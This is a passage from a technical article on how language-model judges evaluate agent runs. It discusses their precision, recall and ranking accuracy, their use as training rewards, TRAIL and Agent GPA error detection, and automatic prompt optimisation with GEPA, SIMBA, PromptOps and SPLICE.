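F1 (which combines precision and recall), accuracy and balanced accuracy all predict correct rankings well, and the differences between them are too small to matter. Precision alone doesn't help predict them, because a judge can raise it by passing only the most obvious successes. The AndroidArena method with Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a precision of 91.1% but recognised only 66.9% of successes, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with the human one. The baseline with Gemini 3 Flash had a lower precision, 87.6%, but its ranking had a correlation of 0.97.

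Like OSCAR's judge, these judges make agents look more alike than they are. The measured gap between two agents is the true gap multiplied by recall + specificity − 1, which is 0.81 for the Gemini judge and 0.60 for the Claude judge. If two agents' true success rates differed by 10 points, the measured gap would be about 8 points with the Gemini judge and 6 with the Claude judge. With only 19 to 67 runs per combination, chance is more likely to reverse a smaller gap.

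Uneven errors also matter. The SPA-Bench method with Qwen2.5-VL separated agents about as much as the Claude judge did, but its ranking correlation was 0.92. It passed far too many runs, so its success rates were the least accurate of all 30 judges, yet it kept most of the combinations in the right order.

The 24 combinations are easier to rank than the entries on a typical leaderboard. Their true success rates range from 14% to 89%, partly because some benchmarks are harder than others. Even with a correlation of 0.97 across that range, the judge may not be able to separate two similar agents on the same tasks.

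When a judge's errors affect two agents equally, the difference between their scores can be right even if both scores are slightly wrong. *Learning to Learn from Multimodal Experience* (2026) compared a web agent with and without a memory system. A model judge measured an improvement of 15.52 percentage points, and human labels on 50 runs from each agent gave 15.53. With so few labelled runs, such a close match is partly luck.

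### Judges as training rewards

The MobileJudgeBench team also trained a phone agent, UI-TARS-7B, with rewards from either the benchmark's own programs or the simple baseline judge running on one of three models. The agent made eight attempts at each task, and training reinforced those that did better than the others. As with SIMA 2's reward judge, wrongly passing a failed attempt taught the agent to repeat the failure. But this team evaluated the trained agents with the benchmark's programs, not the judge used in training.

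| Source of reward | Accuracy of reward | Best success, easy tasks | Best success, all tasks | Final success, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark programs | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5 mini judge | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 judge | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL judge | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

More accurate rewards produced better agents, but the result in the first row is an upper bound. The same programs supplied both the training reward and the final test, so an agent that learned their quirks would score higher on both.

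GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-VL were equally accurate as judges, but GPT-5.2 had a precision of 93.7% and Qwen2.5-VL had 80.2%, so comparing the agents trained with them helps test whether wrong passes do more harm than missed successes. The agent trained with GPT-5.2 did slightly better at its best point, but the two tied at the end of training. The team calls the result suggestive. The evidence may be even weaker, since the reported computing time fits a single training run per judge. The three random seeds refer to repeated tests of the same trained agents, so they can't show how much a second training run would have differed.

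The best judge for training may differ from the best one for ranking. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) tuned a rubric on labelled runs and reduced false passes from 17.3% to 11.5%. The whole difference came from three runs, and overall agreement did not rise significantly.

### Giving the same prompt to another model

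*MobileJudgeBench* gives clear evidence that models make different errors when they follow the same instructions. With GPT-5 mini, at least four of the five older methods were wrong on 48 runs, 30 of which were successes that the judges rejected. With Qwen2.5-VL, at least four were wrong on 78 runs, 71 of which were failures that the judges passed. Only 22 runs were in both groups.

The judges also made mistakes for different reasons. GPT-5 mini often overlooked a success that was no longer visible at the end, or required more than the task did. For example, one agent was asked to "start chatting" and opened a new conversation, which counted as success, but the judges required a sent message. Qwen2.5-VL often ignored a condition, such as by accepting any parking lot when the user had asked for the nearest. A prompt tuned on GPT-5 mini's mistakes would probably instruct the judge to be more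 lenient, but Qwen2.5-VL needs to be stricter.

*iOSWorld* uses GPT-5.4 Mini as its judge, which reads a whole run and decides whether the agent achieved the goal "fully and completely". The team gave the same 128 runs to five other models and compared all six models' verdicts with human labels.

| Judge model | Kappa with people | Share of runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.79 | 35.2% |
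| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.77 | 39.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.72 | 35.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68 | 30.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.67 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 20.3% |

The larger GPT-5.4 did much worse than its smaller relative. It wrongly passed one run and wrongly failed 27. The published error counts imply that people passed 52 of the 128 runs, so GPT-5.4 recognised 25 successes and GPT-5.4 Mini 44. (One table in the paper gives a lower human pass rate, which doesn't fit these counts or the kappas.)

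GPT-5.4 may have agreed less with the annotators because it took "fully and completely" more literally than they did, not because it understood the runs less well. A less strict definition of success might have restored its agreement with them, but the team doesn't report trying one. GPT-5.4 was the safer filter for training data, since it was right about 25 of the 26 runs it passed, compared with 44 of 50 for GPT-5.4 Mini.

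Each iOSWorld run had only one annotator, so some of the disagreement may reflect that person's standards. Kappa with the original judge ranged from 0.64 to 0.92 across the four annotators. But all six models were compared with the same labels, so one annotator's habits can't explain why GPT-5.4 passed so many fewer runs than the others.

Rosset and colleagues tested different scoring models on their 140 development runs, keeping the rubric for each task fixed.

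| Scoring model | Successes rejected | Failures passed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 34% | 0.54 |
| o4-mini | 25% | 7% | 0.66 |
| o3 | 20% | 7% | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 24% | 3% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.1 | 14% | 12% | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 28% | 0% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 26% | 3% | 0.68 |

The last six kappas are close, and repeated runs of the full system with unchanged prompts ranged from 0.64 to 0.71, so the order of these models may be chance. The models differ more clearly in their balance of errors. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 have similar kappas, but GPT-5.1 passes about one failure in eight, while GPT-5.2 passes none. A team that switched between them and checked only kappa could miss this difference, which matters for training data.

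A stricter model can also improve a judge that was too lenient. When Rosset and colleagues ran the prompt of an older web judge, WebVoyager, on GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o, the share of failures it passed fell from 45% to 10%. The share of successes it rejected rose from 24% to 44%, but its kappa still rose from 0.31 to 0.43. The same change of model lowered the kappa of another judge, WebJudge, from 0.44 to 0.33 on these runs, because WebJudge then rejected 57% of the successes.

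Most of these prompts did not come from a systematic search against human labels. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) offers a more direct test, although its judge scored whether texts were faithful to their source data, not agent runs. The prompt was tuned with a DeepSeek model on 540 labelled texts and then given to other models. On 108 held-out texts, DeepSeek's weighted kappa fell from 0.555 to 0.350, while that of Kimi K3, which had played no part in the tuning, stayed at 0.71.

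The authors suspect that the prompt had overfitted to DeepSeek. That would explain why only DeepSeek's agreement fell so far, though with 108 texts the drop could be due to chance. The result suggests that a tuned prompt can contain both an account of what people want, which should help any capable model, and corrections for one model's mistakes, which may do nothing for another model or make it worse.

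A judge's agreement with human labels can fall when the agent changes, even if the judge stays the same. The iOSWorld team developed its comparison on runs by Claude Opus 4.6 and then labelled 32 runs from each of two other agents. Agreement fell from 89% to 75% for Gemini 3 Flash and 81% for GPT-5.4 Mini. With so few runs, the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

Checking a new judge model is much cheaper than checking a new agent, because researchers can reuse the old runs and their human labels and pay only for the model calls. A new agent produces new runs, which somebody has to label.

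## Agent GPA: several narrow judges tested on a separate split of labelled agent errors

Labelling takes even longer when people mark every mistake in a run instead of only deciding whether it succeeded. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) report in *TRAIL* that they spent nearly two hours on each run, including four rounds of checks. These labels show developers which step to fix and let researchers test whether a judge finds the same mistakes as people. A team at the data company Snowflake tuned a set of narrow judges, called Agent GPA, on half of TRAIL's web-research runs and tested them this way on the other half.

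### TRAIL: 841 errors in 148 runs

TRAIL contains 117 runs on GAIA, a set of questions that mostly require web research, and 31 on SWE-bench, where an agent fixes bugs in software. Each run is a structured log divided into spans, each recording one operation, such as a call to a model or a tool. Four people with software engineering experience marked 841 errors. For each error, they recorded the span, the type, the evidence, a short explanation and whether the impact was low, medium or high.

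Reviewers later checked 63 of the runs and changed about 5% of the spans. Deshpande and colleagues take this as a sign of high agreement between annotators. But a reviewer who sees an existing label may simply accept it, so two people labelling independently would probably disagree more often.

The original TRAIL judge is a model given a single prompt to read the whole log and list every error with its type and span. The best model in the 2025 test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the type and span right for only 18% of errors on GAIA and 5% on SWE-bench. Some logs were too long for the models to read.

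### What each judge looks for

*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of judging an agent's behaviour among several judges. GPA stands for goal, plan and action. Every judge reads the same log, with repeated messages removed, but each prompt covers only one aspect of how the goal, plan and actions fit together.

The following invented run combines real mistakes from TRAIL and the team's prompts. A user asks how many years it took, according to the charity Girls Who Code, for women's share of computer scientists to fall from 37% to 24%. A manager agent plans to find the figure and verify it, but the plan names no tools. The manager writes that it will call its search agent, but its code only prints the request. When it does call the search agent, that agent repeatedly sends an invalid argument to a tool for scrolling down a page. The manager then answers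 "30 years" from memory.

| Judge | What it checks | What it should report |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Fulfilment | Whether the result meets the request | The answer is a number of years, but nothing in the run supports it |
| Plan Quality | Whether the plan suits the goal and the tools | The plan names no tools |
| Plan Adherence | Whether the actions follow the plan | The manager skipped the planned verification |
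| Tool Selection | Whether the agent chose the right tool | The manager used the code interpreter instead of the search agent |
| Tool Calling | Whether inputs were valid and outputs read correctly | The scrolling tool takes no arguments |
| Logical Consistency | Whether each claim rests on earlier evidence | The manager treated a remembered figure as established |
| Execution Efficiency | Whether the agent wasted steps | The search agent repeated a call that had already failed |

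Each judge lists problems with their span numbers and gives the run a score from 0 to 3. The comparison with TRAIL's labels uses every judge except Goal Fulfilment. Some errors, such as the repeated scrolling call, fall under more than one judge, and people assigned each test error to about two judges on average.

### What the team tuned, and on which runs

Jia and colleagues randomly split the 117 GAIA runs into a development set of 58 runs with 289 errors and a test set of 59 runs with 281 errors. Each judging prompt combines a general definition with instructions specific to this agent. The team wrote those instructions by hand, including a description of the agent, an output template and one or two examples from the development set. They revised the prompts repeatedly, aiming mainly for high recall.

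The paper describes no tuning on the test runs for its main result, so those runs can serve as a held-out set. The separation was imperfect because people read the test errors to assign them to judges, and the paper doesn't show that the judges' definitions were final by then. Still, the judges found 93% of the errors in the development set and 95% in the test set, so there is no sign of overfitting.

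But both parts come from the same agent, so the test can't show how well the prompts would work on a different agent. One exemplar concerns a plan that lacks its required closing marker. Any run of this agent could contain that mistake, so the exemplar can help on its unseen runs and still be useless for other agents.

In a revised version of the paper, Jia and colleagues also tuned the general prompts with GEPA, a program that uses a language model to rewrite prompts based on the mistakes they lead to. The table gives recall on the test parts, including 16 SWE-bench runs. Another model did the grading, and each result is an average over three runs.

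| Judge and test runs | General prompt | With hand-written instructions | Tuned with GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical Consistency, GAIA | 57.9% | 83.6% | 88.8% |
| Plan Quality, GAIA | 33.3% | 52.4% | 76.2% |
| Tool Calling, SWE-bench | 70.8% | 55.5% | 84.7% |

GEPA's lead over the hand-written instructions on Plan Quality is only about three of the 14 test errors that people assigned to that judge. Its lead on Logical Consistency is about seven errors out of 140. The hand-written instructions made Tool Calling worse on SWE-bench, so adding detail to a prompt doesn't always help. GEPA's prompt for Logical Consistency also tells the judge to look for the closing marker, a quirk of the agent that the team had already included by hand.

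The team did not keep tuning and test runs separate when it tuned the prompts for consistency. A second optimiser used 15 of the 31 SWE-bench runs to search for a Tool Calling prompt whose scores varied less when the judge read the same run several times. The team then measured consistency on all 31 runs, and Krippendorff's alpha between repeated readings rose from 0.539 to 0.743. The search compared new scores with those from the initial prompt, not with human scores, so the increase doesn't show that the judge agreed more with people.

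### The test results

Three people checked whether the judges' reports described each human-marked error and cited the correct span. The older judge in the table uses TRAIL's single prompt, plus the same description of the agent given to the narrow judges.

| Test errors | Six narrow judges | Older judge |
|---|---|---|
| Low impact, found | 46 of 57 (81%) | 13 of 57 (23%) |
| Medium impact, found | 92 of 95 (97%) | 39 of 95 (41%) |
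| High impact, found | 129 of 129 (100%) | 102 of 129 (79%) |
| All, found | 267 of 281 (95%) | 154 of 281 (55%) |
| All, found and located | 241 of 281 (86%) | 138 of 281 (49%) |

Without the description of the agent, the older judge still found 151 errors but located only 87. The description seems to help a judge cite the right span more than it helps the judge notice an error.

The figures depend on how strictly the graders matched reports to errors. With identical Tool Calling prompts, human graders found that the judge caught 96.9% of the errors it was meant to catch, while the model that graded the later experiments put this at 78.6%. Graders might disagree, for example, on whether a report that "the agent misused its tools" matches a particular error. The 95% figure is therefore less certain than the large gap between the two systems.

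A judge can also find most errors and still score runs differently from people. The Execution Efficiency judge found 93% of the errors assigned to it, but its score matched the human score on only 36% of test runs, compared with an average of 73% across all six judges. The team had already merged the two middle scores because judges often confused them. The team suspects that the Execution Efficiency judge scored runs too low because it reported problems unrelated to efficiency.

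The internal dataset is much smaller, with 17 runs of Snowflake's own data-analysis agent. On a three-point scale, the Logical Consistency judge matched the human rating on 13 runs and the Execution Efficiency judge on 15, which gives the published average of 82%. Both judges used Claude Sonnet 4. With GPT-4.1, the Logical Consistency judge matched the human rating on only 5 runs.

### Finding more errors by reporting more

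Coverage of human-marked errors is a form of recall, so a judge can raise it by reporting more problems, whether or not they are real. On TRAIL's GAIA runs, 383 of 977 spans contain an error. A judge that flagged all 977 would catch every faulty span, but only 39% of its flags would be right.

Jia and colleagues publish a precision for each judge, but it leaves out reports of errors that people hadn't marked, so it doesn't measure false alarms in the usual sense. The published accuracies can be reproduced only by limiting the calculation to the 281 errors that people marked. The Tool Calling judge, for example, reported 141 of those errors. People had assigned 124 of the 141 to that judge, which gives its precision of 88%, and had assigned the other 17 to other judges.

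| Judge | Errors assigned to it | Of these, found | Other marked errors found | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool Selection | 104 | 101 | 55 | 156 |
| Logical Consistency | 140 | 116 | 36 | 152 |
| Execution Efficiency | 119 | 111 | 35 | 146 |
| Tool Calling | 128 | 124 | 17 | 141 |
| Plan Adherence | 65 | 58 | 53 | 111 |
| Plan Quality | 14 | 10 | 17 | 27 |

Jia and colleagues argue that the true precision is probably higher than the published figures, because their judges found real errors that TRAIL's annotators had missed. But the calculation excludes all reports of errors the annotators had not marked, whether genuine or false, and the paper gives no count of them.

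The table also shows that the advantage comes from pooling. The best narrow judge found 156 errors, and the older judge found 154. If six judges found errors at the rates in the table and their misses were independent, together they would miss only 2.7% of errors. The actual judges missed 5%, so their high coverage does not require that each be an expert in its own area, only that they miss different errors. Different prompts may help with that. A fairer comparison would run the older judge six times, pool its reports, and count the false alarms of both systems.

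Some evidence suggests that splitting the work can help without simply producing more false alarms. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that assesses each span separately. The same model located errors several times more accurately this way than when it judged the whole log at once. The system also raised F1 for error categories by up to 38% over the best earlier method. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), which gives a judge one criterion for each of TRAIL's 21 error categories, points out that F1 matters because it also counts false alarms, while TRAIL's location score measures only recall.

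Clean runs test for false alarms more directly. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), one judge that examined runs step by step raised a false alarm on every clean run, while a larger one raised none. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) introduces a collection of 1,000 runs with every span labelled as an error or not, so researchers can count false alarms span by span. But every run contains at least one error, so researchers can't use the collection to measure how often a judge would find fault with a clean run.

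### Counsel: people check the judges' reports

When nobody has labelled every span, people can check the errors that the judges report. Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) did this in *Counsel* for 225 runs by customer-service and data-analysis agents. Their judges examined each step with only the earlier part of the run as context, and wrote a critique whenever they found an error. Three experienced data scientists then read the critiques alongside the full run and sorted them into three categories: the judge flagged the right step and explained the error soundly, the judge flagged the right step but explained the error poorly, or there was no error to report.

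All three annotators first labelled the same 15 runs, where their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was about 0.78, and then split the rest. Checking a run took 20 to 30 minutes.

| Judge | Critiques | Right step, sound explanation | Right step, poor explanation | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning | 430 | 250 (58%) | 112 (26%) | 68 (16%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning | 453 | 157 (35%) | 109 (24%) | 187 (41%) |
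| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 148 (60%) | 68 (27%) | 32 (13%) |
| All | 1,131 | 555 (49%) | 289 (26%) | 287 (25%) |

A quarter of the critiques were false alarms, and another quarter identified a faulty step but explained it badly. A developer who acted on one of those explanations might fix the wrong thing. Pisupati and colleagues report that their strongest judge scored about 88% for location and 65% for reasoning, slightly higher than any judge's totals across both kinds of agent.

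At the high reasoning setting, GPT-OSS-120B identified 362 faulty steps, up from 266 at the low setting, even though it wrote 23 fewer critiques. Qwen3 had the fewest false alarms but identified only 216 faulty steps.

Counsel can't show what share of all errors any of these judges found, because people reviewed only the steps that a judge had flagged. The annotators also read each critique before deciding whether it was right, which may have swayed them. The judge's reasons may have had the same effect in Rosset and colleagues' study of web agents.

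The same kind of review would supply the count missing from Agent GPA. Suppose its six judges made 600 distinct reports on the test runs, and 267 matched human-marked errors while 333 did not. If people confirmed 250 of the extra reports, 86% of all reports would be right, compared with 61% if they confirmed only 100. Coverage of the marked errors would be 95% in both cases. In the first case, though, the runs would contain at least 531 errors, and the 95% would apply only to the 281 that people had originally marked.

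## Automatic search for a judging prompt: PromptOps and SPLICE

GEPA, which rewrote some of the Agent GPA prompts for Jia and colleagues, is one of several optimisers that search for a better judging prompt automatically. An optimiser automates the step in which somebody studies the judge's disagreements with people and revises the prompt. Two papers from November 2026 tested optimisers on judges. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) compared five optimisers and followed the tuned judges after the data had changed. *SPLICE* (Acharya, Studans and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new optimiser and applied it to a judge's rubric, among other things. The judges in both papers score chatbot replies, not the behaviour of robots or other embodied agents, so the results are only indirect evidence about trajectory judges.

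### What an optimiser searches for

An optimiser looks for the prompt C that gives the highest agreement A on the tuning set:

C* = argmax A(C), where A(C) = (1/n) × Σ a(j, h).

Here j is the judge's score for an item under prompt C, h is the human score, and a measures how well the two match. For pass-or-fail verdicts, a can be 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. For numerical scores, a can be −|j − h|, which makes the best prompt the one with the lowest mean absolute error. Rank correlation can also serve as A, but it is undefined for a single item.

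No program can try every prompt. Acharya and colleagues treat a prompt as a series of sections, each with a limited number of possible wordings. Even five sections with ten wordings each make 100,000 prompts, and trying them all on 100 rated runs would take ten million calls to the judge. Optimisers therefore try a small number of prompts and differ mainly in how they choose the next one.

### One round on three robot runs

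Suppose people have rated three runs of the dishwasher task. The robot puts the mug on the top rack in all three, and the starting prompt's only criteria are that the mug is there and the door is closed.

| Run | People | Starting prompt | Prompt with a rule about gaps | Prompt with a rule about damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Door left slightly open | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 2. Door closed, with a shadow along its edge | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
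| 3. Door closed, but the arm broke a glass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Correct verdicts | | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

GEPA gives a second model the judge's mistakes on runs 1 and 3, along with the judge's written reasons. The second model diagnoses each mistake and writes a new prompt to correct it. One new prompt adds that a door with a visible gap isn't closed, and the other adds that a run with damage is a failure. GEPA first tries new prompts on a small batch of runs. If the batch consists of runs 1 and 3, the judge gets one run right with each new prompt and neither right with the starting prompt, so GEPA then tries both new prompts on all three runs.

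The gap rule is no better overall than the starting prompt, because the judge mistakes the shadow in run 2 for a gap. An optimiser that kept only the prompt with the best average would discard it. GEPA keeps it, because no other prompt gets run 1 right. GEPA also keeps the damage rule, which gets runs 2 and 3 right, but no longer uses the starting prompt. Prompts chosen this way form a Pareto front. *GEPA* (2025), which introduced the program, describes combining the lessons of different prompts on the front. Here that would mean putting both rules in one prompt, which would leave only the shadow error to fix in the next round.

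SIMBA, another of the five optimisers, also uses records of what the judge did, but it changes the prompt in smaller steps. Each step either adds one rule or changes the list of exemplars. For example, it could add the rule about gaps or insert run 1 with the human verdict "fail" and no explanation. SIMBA keeps several versions of the prompt and tests them repeatedly on small batches.

The third optimiser, which Kleinkop and colleagues call Rubric Synthesis, changes only the rubric. A stronger model reads the current rubric and up to 21 or 32 rated items, depending on the setting, then writes six new rubrics from scratch and six revisions of the current one. The program puts each into the prompt, scores the 12 new prompts and the old one on the same batch, and keeps the best. In the robot example, one of the 12 might define success as "mug on the top rack, door closed with no gap, and nothing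 broken". The smallest setting uses a batch of only five items, so the winning prompt may have scored best by chance.

The last two optimisers leave the instructions unchanged and choose sets of exemplars, each in a different way. Three rated runs give only eight possible sets, including the empty one. With 32 rated items and up to 16 exemplars per set, there are about 2.4 billion, and the larger of the paper's two settings for this task tries 32 of them.

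- Simulated annealing adds, removes or replaces one exemplar at a time. It always accepts a better set and sometimes accepts a worse one, so that it doesn't get stuck. In the usual version, it accepts a set whose error is higher by Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T), where the "temperature" T falls as the search goes on. With the paper's starting temperature of 1.36, it would accept an increase of 0.1 in the error 93% of the time. If T is multiplied by 0.66 after each step, that probability is about 1% after ten steps.
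- A tree-structured Parzen estimator builds one statistical model of the sets that have worked well and another of the rest. It then tries sets that are much more likely under the first model than under the second.

Kleinkop and colleagues exclude the chosen exemplars from the items used to compare prompts. Otherwise a judge could score well on run 1 because the prompt contained the answer.

### Error and cost in PromptOps

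Kleinkop and colleagues used 600 online-shop conversations in German and English, which people had rated for bias, toxicity and personalisation. In each test, the judge scored 500 turns one after another. After each turn, the system received the average of three human ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. It retuned the prompt after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, using only turns that the judge had already scored.

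The judges were GPT-5.4 nano and a compressed version of Gemma 4 that ran on the team's own computers. GPT-5.4 served as the stronger model during tuning. The team tried 23 configurations, including different sizes of the same optimiser and pipelines that ran two or three optimisers in a row. They ran each one on three streams and recorded the error and the number of tokens (the units of text that models process and companies charge for).

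With the GPT judge, a small version of SIMBA followed by Rubric Synthesis had the lowest error, about 0.48 points. With Gemma, a medium version of SIMBA reached an error of 0.50 using about 18.7 million tokens, and a larger version used 26.3 million without doing better. The good options that used the fewest tokens with Gemma were all forms of Rubric Synthesis. Out of 23 configurations, only the small and medium versions of Rubric Synthesis were on the Pareto front for both judges, meaning no other configuration used fewer tokens and was also more accurate.

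The paper concludes that no single optimiser is best. The team acknowledges that three repetitions are too few to rank configurations with similar errors, but the results give no reason to expect the best choice for one judge to be best for another. Running more optimisers in a row often added cost without reducing the error.

An error of 0.48 is harder to interpret. Kleinkop and colleagues recommend comparing a judge with the agreement between people, but they don't report that agreement for these conversations. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the three ratings it averages come from three people or cover the three qualities. The starting prompt covers only bias, so if the average covers all three qualities, a judge using that prompt was rating the wrong thing.

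The starting prompt, which a program generated from a one-sentence description, also tells the judge to "compare the inputs" and score each one relative to the others, although the judge is given only one reply at a time. It doesn't define the scores between 1 and 5 either. An optimiser can gain a lot by repairing such a prompt, but might gain much less on one that a careful person had written.

### What happened when the stream changed

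Kleinkop and colleagues then built streams in which the mix of human scores changed abruptly after turn 214. They measured improvement as

100 × (untuned error − tuned error) / untuned error,

so a negative value means that the tuned prompt was worse than the one the team had started with. The table gives median improvements, in percent, for one type of stream. The retunings after the change took place at turns 265 and 417.

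| Judge and optimiser | Before the change | Just after it | After one retuning | After two retunings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Rubric Synthesis (medium) | 58.0 | −12.1 | 10.8 | 24.9 |
| GPT, GEPA followed by exemplar selection | 50.6 | 20.5 | 25.9 | 27.0 |
| GPT, exemplar selection (small) | 10.5 | 5.1 | 9.3 | 10.9 |
| Gemma, Rubric Synthesis (large) | 59.2 | −11.0 | 16.0 | 38.6 |
| Gemma, SIMBA (medium) | 58.7 | 31.3 | 45.8 | 51.0 |
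| Gemma, exemplar selection (large) | 39.7 | 39.5 | 33.8 | 32.1 |

In the first row, the judge went from 58% better than the untuned prompt to 12% worse, and two retunings restored less than half of the original improvement. Other configurations lost much less. Exemplar selection with Gemma was hardly affected, but the small version with GPT had improved little over the untuned prompt in the first place.

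These percentages mix changes in the tuned judge with changes in the untuned one. In the first row, the tuned judge's error rose from 0.37 to 0.66, while the published figures imply that the untuned judge's error fell from about 0.88 to 0.59 because the new mix of turns suited it better. These implied figures are rough, since the medians may come from different streams. After the first retuning, the tuned judge's error was slightly higher, at 0.69. This looked like a recovery only because the untuned judge's error had risen more. The tuned judge's error did not fall until the second retuning, when it reached 0.52.

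This judge did much worse on a second type of stream. Its error rose from 0.36 to 1.10 after the change and to 1.33 after the first retuning, more than twice the untuned prompt's error, then fell to 0.44 after the second retuning. On a third type, the same configuration's improvement rose from 1% before the change to 27% after it. A change in the data can therefore help or harm a tuned prompt, depending on the direction of the change.

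The first retuning may have done so little good because of how the system chose its data. By default, it wrote new prompts from the turns since the last retuning and compared them on turns from the period before that. At turn 265, it therefore wrote prompts from turns 164 to 265, half of which came after the change, but chose among them using turns 96 to 163, which all came before it, so a rubric that suited the new turns could lose to one that suited the old ones. At turn 417, half of the turns used to choose the prompt came from after the change, and the judge recovered. The paper does not test this explanation. Researchers who retune a judge after a change could avoid the problem by including new items in the set they use to choose the prompt.

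### Whether the tuned prompt had overfitted

Kleinkop and colleagues say the drop is consistent with the rubric having specialised to earlier feedback, but add that "our experiments do not establish overfitting as its causal explanation".

Their data are evidence against overfitting in the narrow sense of a prompt learning the quirks of individual items. The 58% improvement comes from turns 164 to 214, which the optimiser had never used because the judge scored them after the retuning at turn 163. A held-out set from the early part of the stream would therefore have given no warning.

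A prompt can instead suit the mix of items it was tuned on. Suppose a robot succeeds in 10% of its runs, and an optimiser must choose between two prompts for the model that judges them. The strict prompt has 60% recall and 98% specificity, and the lenient prompt has 95% recall and 85% specificity.

| Share of runs that succeed | Accuracy of strict prompt | Accuracy of lenient prompt |
|---|---|---|
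| 10% | 94% | 86% |
| 70% | 71% | 92% |

An optimiser that maximises accuracy will choose the strict prompt. If a new version of the robot then succeeds in 70% of its runs, the judge's overall accuracy falls from 94% to 71%, even though its accuracy on successful runs and its accuracy on failed runs are both unchanged. An optimiser that maximised balanced accuracy would have chosen the lenient prompt from the start, because it scores 90% on that measure and the strict prompt scores 79%. The choice of measure can therefore reduce this specialisation, but it can't help if the new runs contain situations that the old ones did not.

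One way to separate these explanations would be to match old and new turns by human score, then run the same tuned prompt on both sets. If the error were similar on both, the change in the mix of human scores would explain the drop. If it were still much higher on the new turns, something else about them would be causing the rubric to fail.

### When to retune

Kleinkop and colleagues also tried retuning whenever the average error over recent turns reached a limit, instead of at fixed points. They tested averages over the last 20 and 50 turns, with limits of 0.4 and 0.6. The most sensitive setting, with 20 turns and a limit of 0.4, worked best, lowering the overall error of Rubric Synthesis from 0.53 to 0.47 and that of GEPA to 0.49. The paper gives GEPA's error on the fixed schedule as 0.59 in one place and 0.55 in another, so the size of its improvement is uncertain.

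The most sensitive setting may have performed best mainly because it retuned more often. Few judges had an error below 0.4 for long, so the system would have retuned after nearly every block of 20 turns. That is up to 25 times in a stream, compared with six on the fixed schedule.

The bigger practical obstacle is that this method needs a human rating soon after every turn, and people who were already rating every turn wouldn't need the judge. Kleinkop and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback is sparse, late and often disputed. A more realistic version would have people rate a small random sample of new runs. But with only 20 ratings across 1,000 runs, a judge could judge badly for hundreds of runs before anyone noticed.

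### SPLICE: searching a rubric section by section

Acharya and colleagues, who worked at Amazon Web Services, divide the prompt into named sections and let the user freeze any of them. In a judging prompt, one might freeze the reply format. The optimiser, SPLICE, then repeats four steps:

1. A model reads examples of the judge's successes and failures and comments on each section that may change. It also summarises what to move away from, what to move towards and what to preserve.
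2. A second model uses these comments to write several new versions of each current prompt.
3. The judge scores a validation set with each new prompt, and a program computes the agreement.
4. SPLICE keeps the best prompts from among the old and new ones. It can reserve places for good prompts with a different parent, so that one family doesn't take over.

SPLICE can also penalise prompt length by maximising A(C) − λ × κ(C), where κ(C) is the fractional increase in length over the starting prompt and λ sets the size of the penalty. All the reported runs used λ = 0, so they had no length penalty.

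To test judges, the team used HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset in which people rated chatbot answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They measured agreement as the Spearman correlation between the judge's ratings and people's, averaged over the five qualities. They based each round of comments on 64 answers and compared prompts on 400 others. The table gives averages over six judge models, from Qwen3-32B to Claude Opus 4.6.

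| Method | Mean correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Starting rubric, written by hand | 0.555 |
| Best of 5 rewrites | 0.546 |
| Best of 10 rewrites | 0.484 |
| Best of 15 rewrites | 0.518 |
| Repeated search, one prompt kept per round | 0.610 |
| Repeated search, several new prompts kept per round | 0.673 |
| SPLICE (several prompts kept, old ones included) | 0.674 |

Repeated search with feedback clearly did better here than asking a model for 15 rewrites and taking the best. It was also more dependable across judge models. For one Qwen model, the correlation fell to 0.18 with a single rewrite but reached 0.614 with SPLICE.

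But the comparison is not quite fair to the simpler method. Best-of-15 sampling discards the starting rubric even if all 15 rewrites are worse, which is the only reason it can score below its starting point on the set used to choose the rubric. If it had kept the old rubric as an option, its average score on that set would have been at least 0.555. The rewrites were also generated without comments on the judge's mistakes, and repeated search tries many more prompts. On a different task, a set of science questions, SPLICE used 12 to 41 times as many tokens as the simpler method, not counting those used to score the candidates.

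The best of ten rewrites should on average do at least as well as the best of five, but here it did worse by 0.062. Chance can evidently produce differences of that size, and the experiment was not repeated. The difference of 0.001 between the two best methods is therefore no evidence that either is better. The gain of 0.119 over the starting rubric is more convincing, but it was measured on the same 400 answers that SPLICE used to choose its prompts, so selection bias may have inflated it. Acharya and colleagues did not compare SPLICE with GEPA on this task.

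The team proves that the score of SPLICE's best prompt never falls during a search. This holds because SPLICE keeps old prompts in the running and remembers their scores, so it is a guarantee about the validation set and not about new items. The paper also works out what it would take to have a similar guarantee for true agreement. If the search scored every prompt on n fresh items in each round, the best prompt's true score would fall by more than ε in a round with probability at most δ, provided that

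n ≥ (c/ε²) × ln(W(1 + k)/δ).

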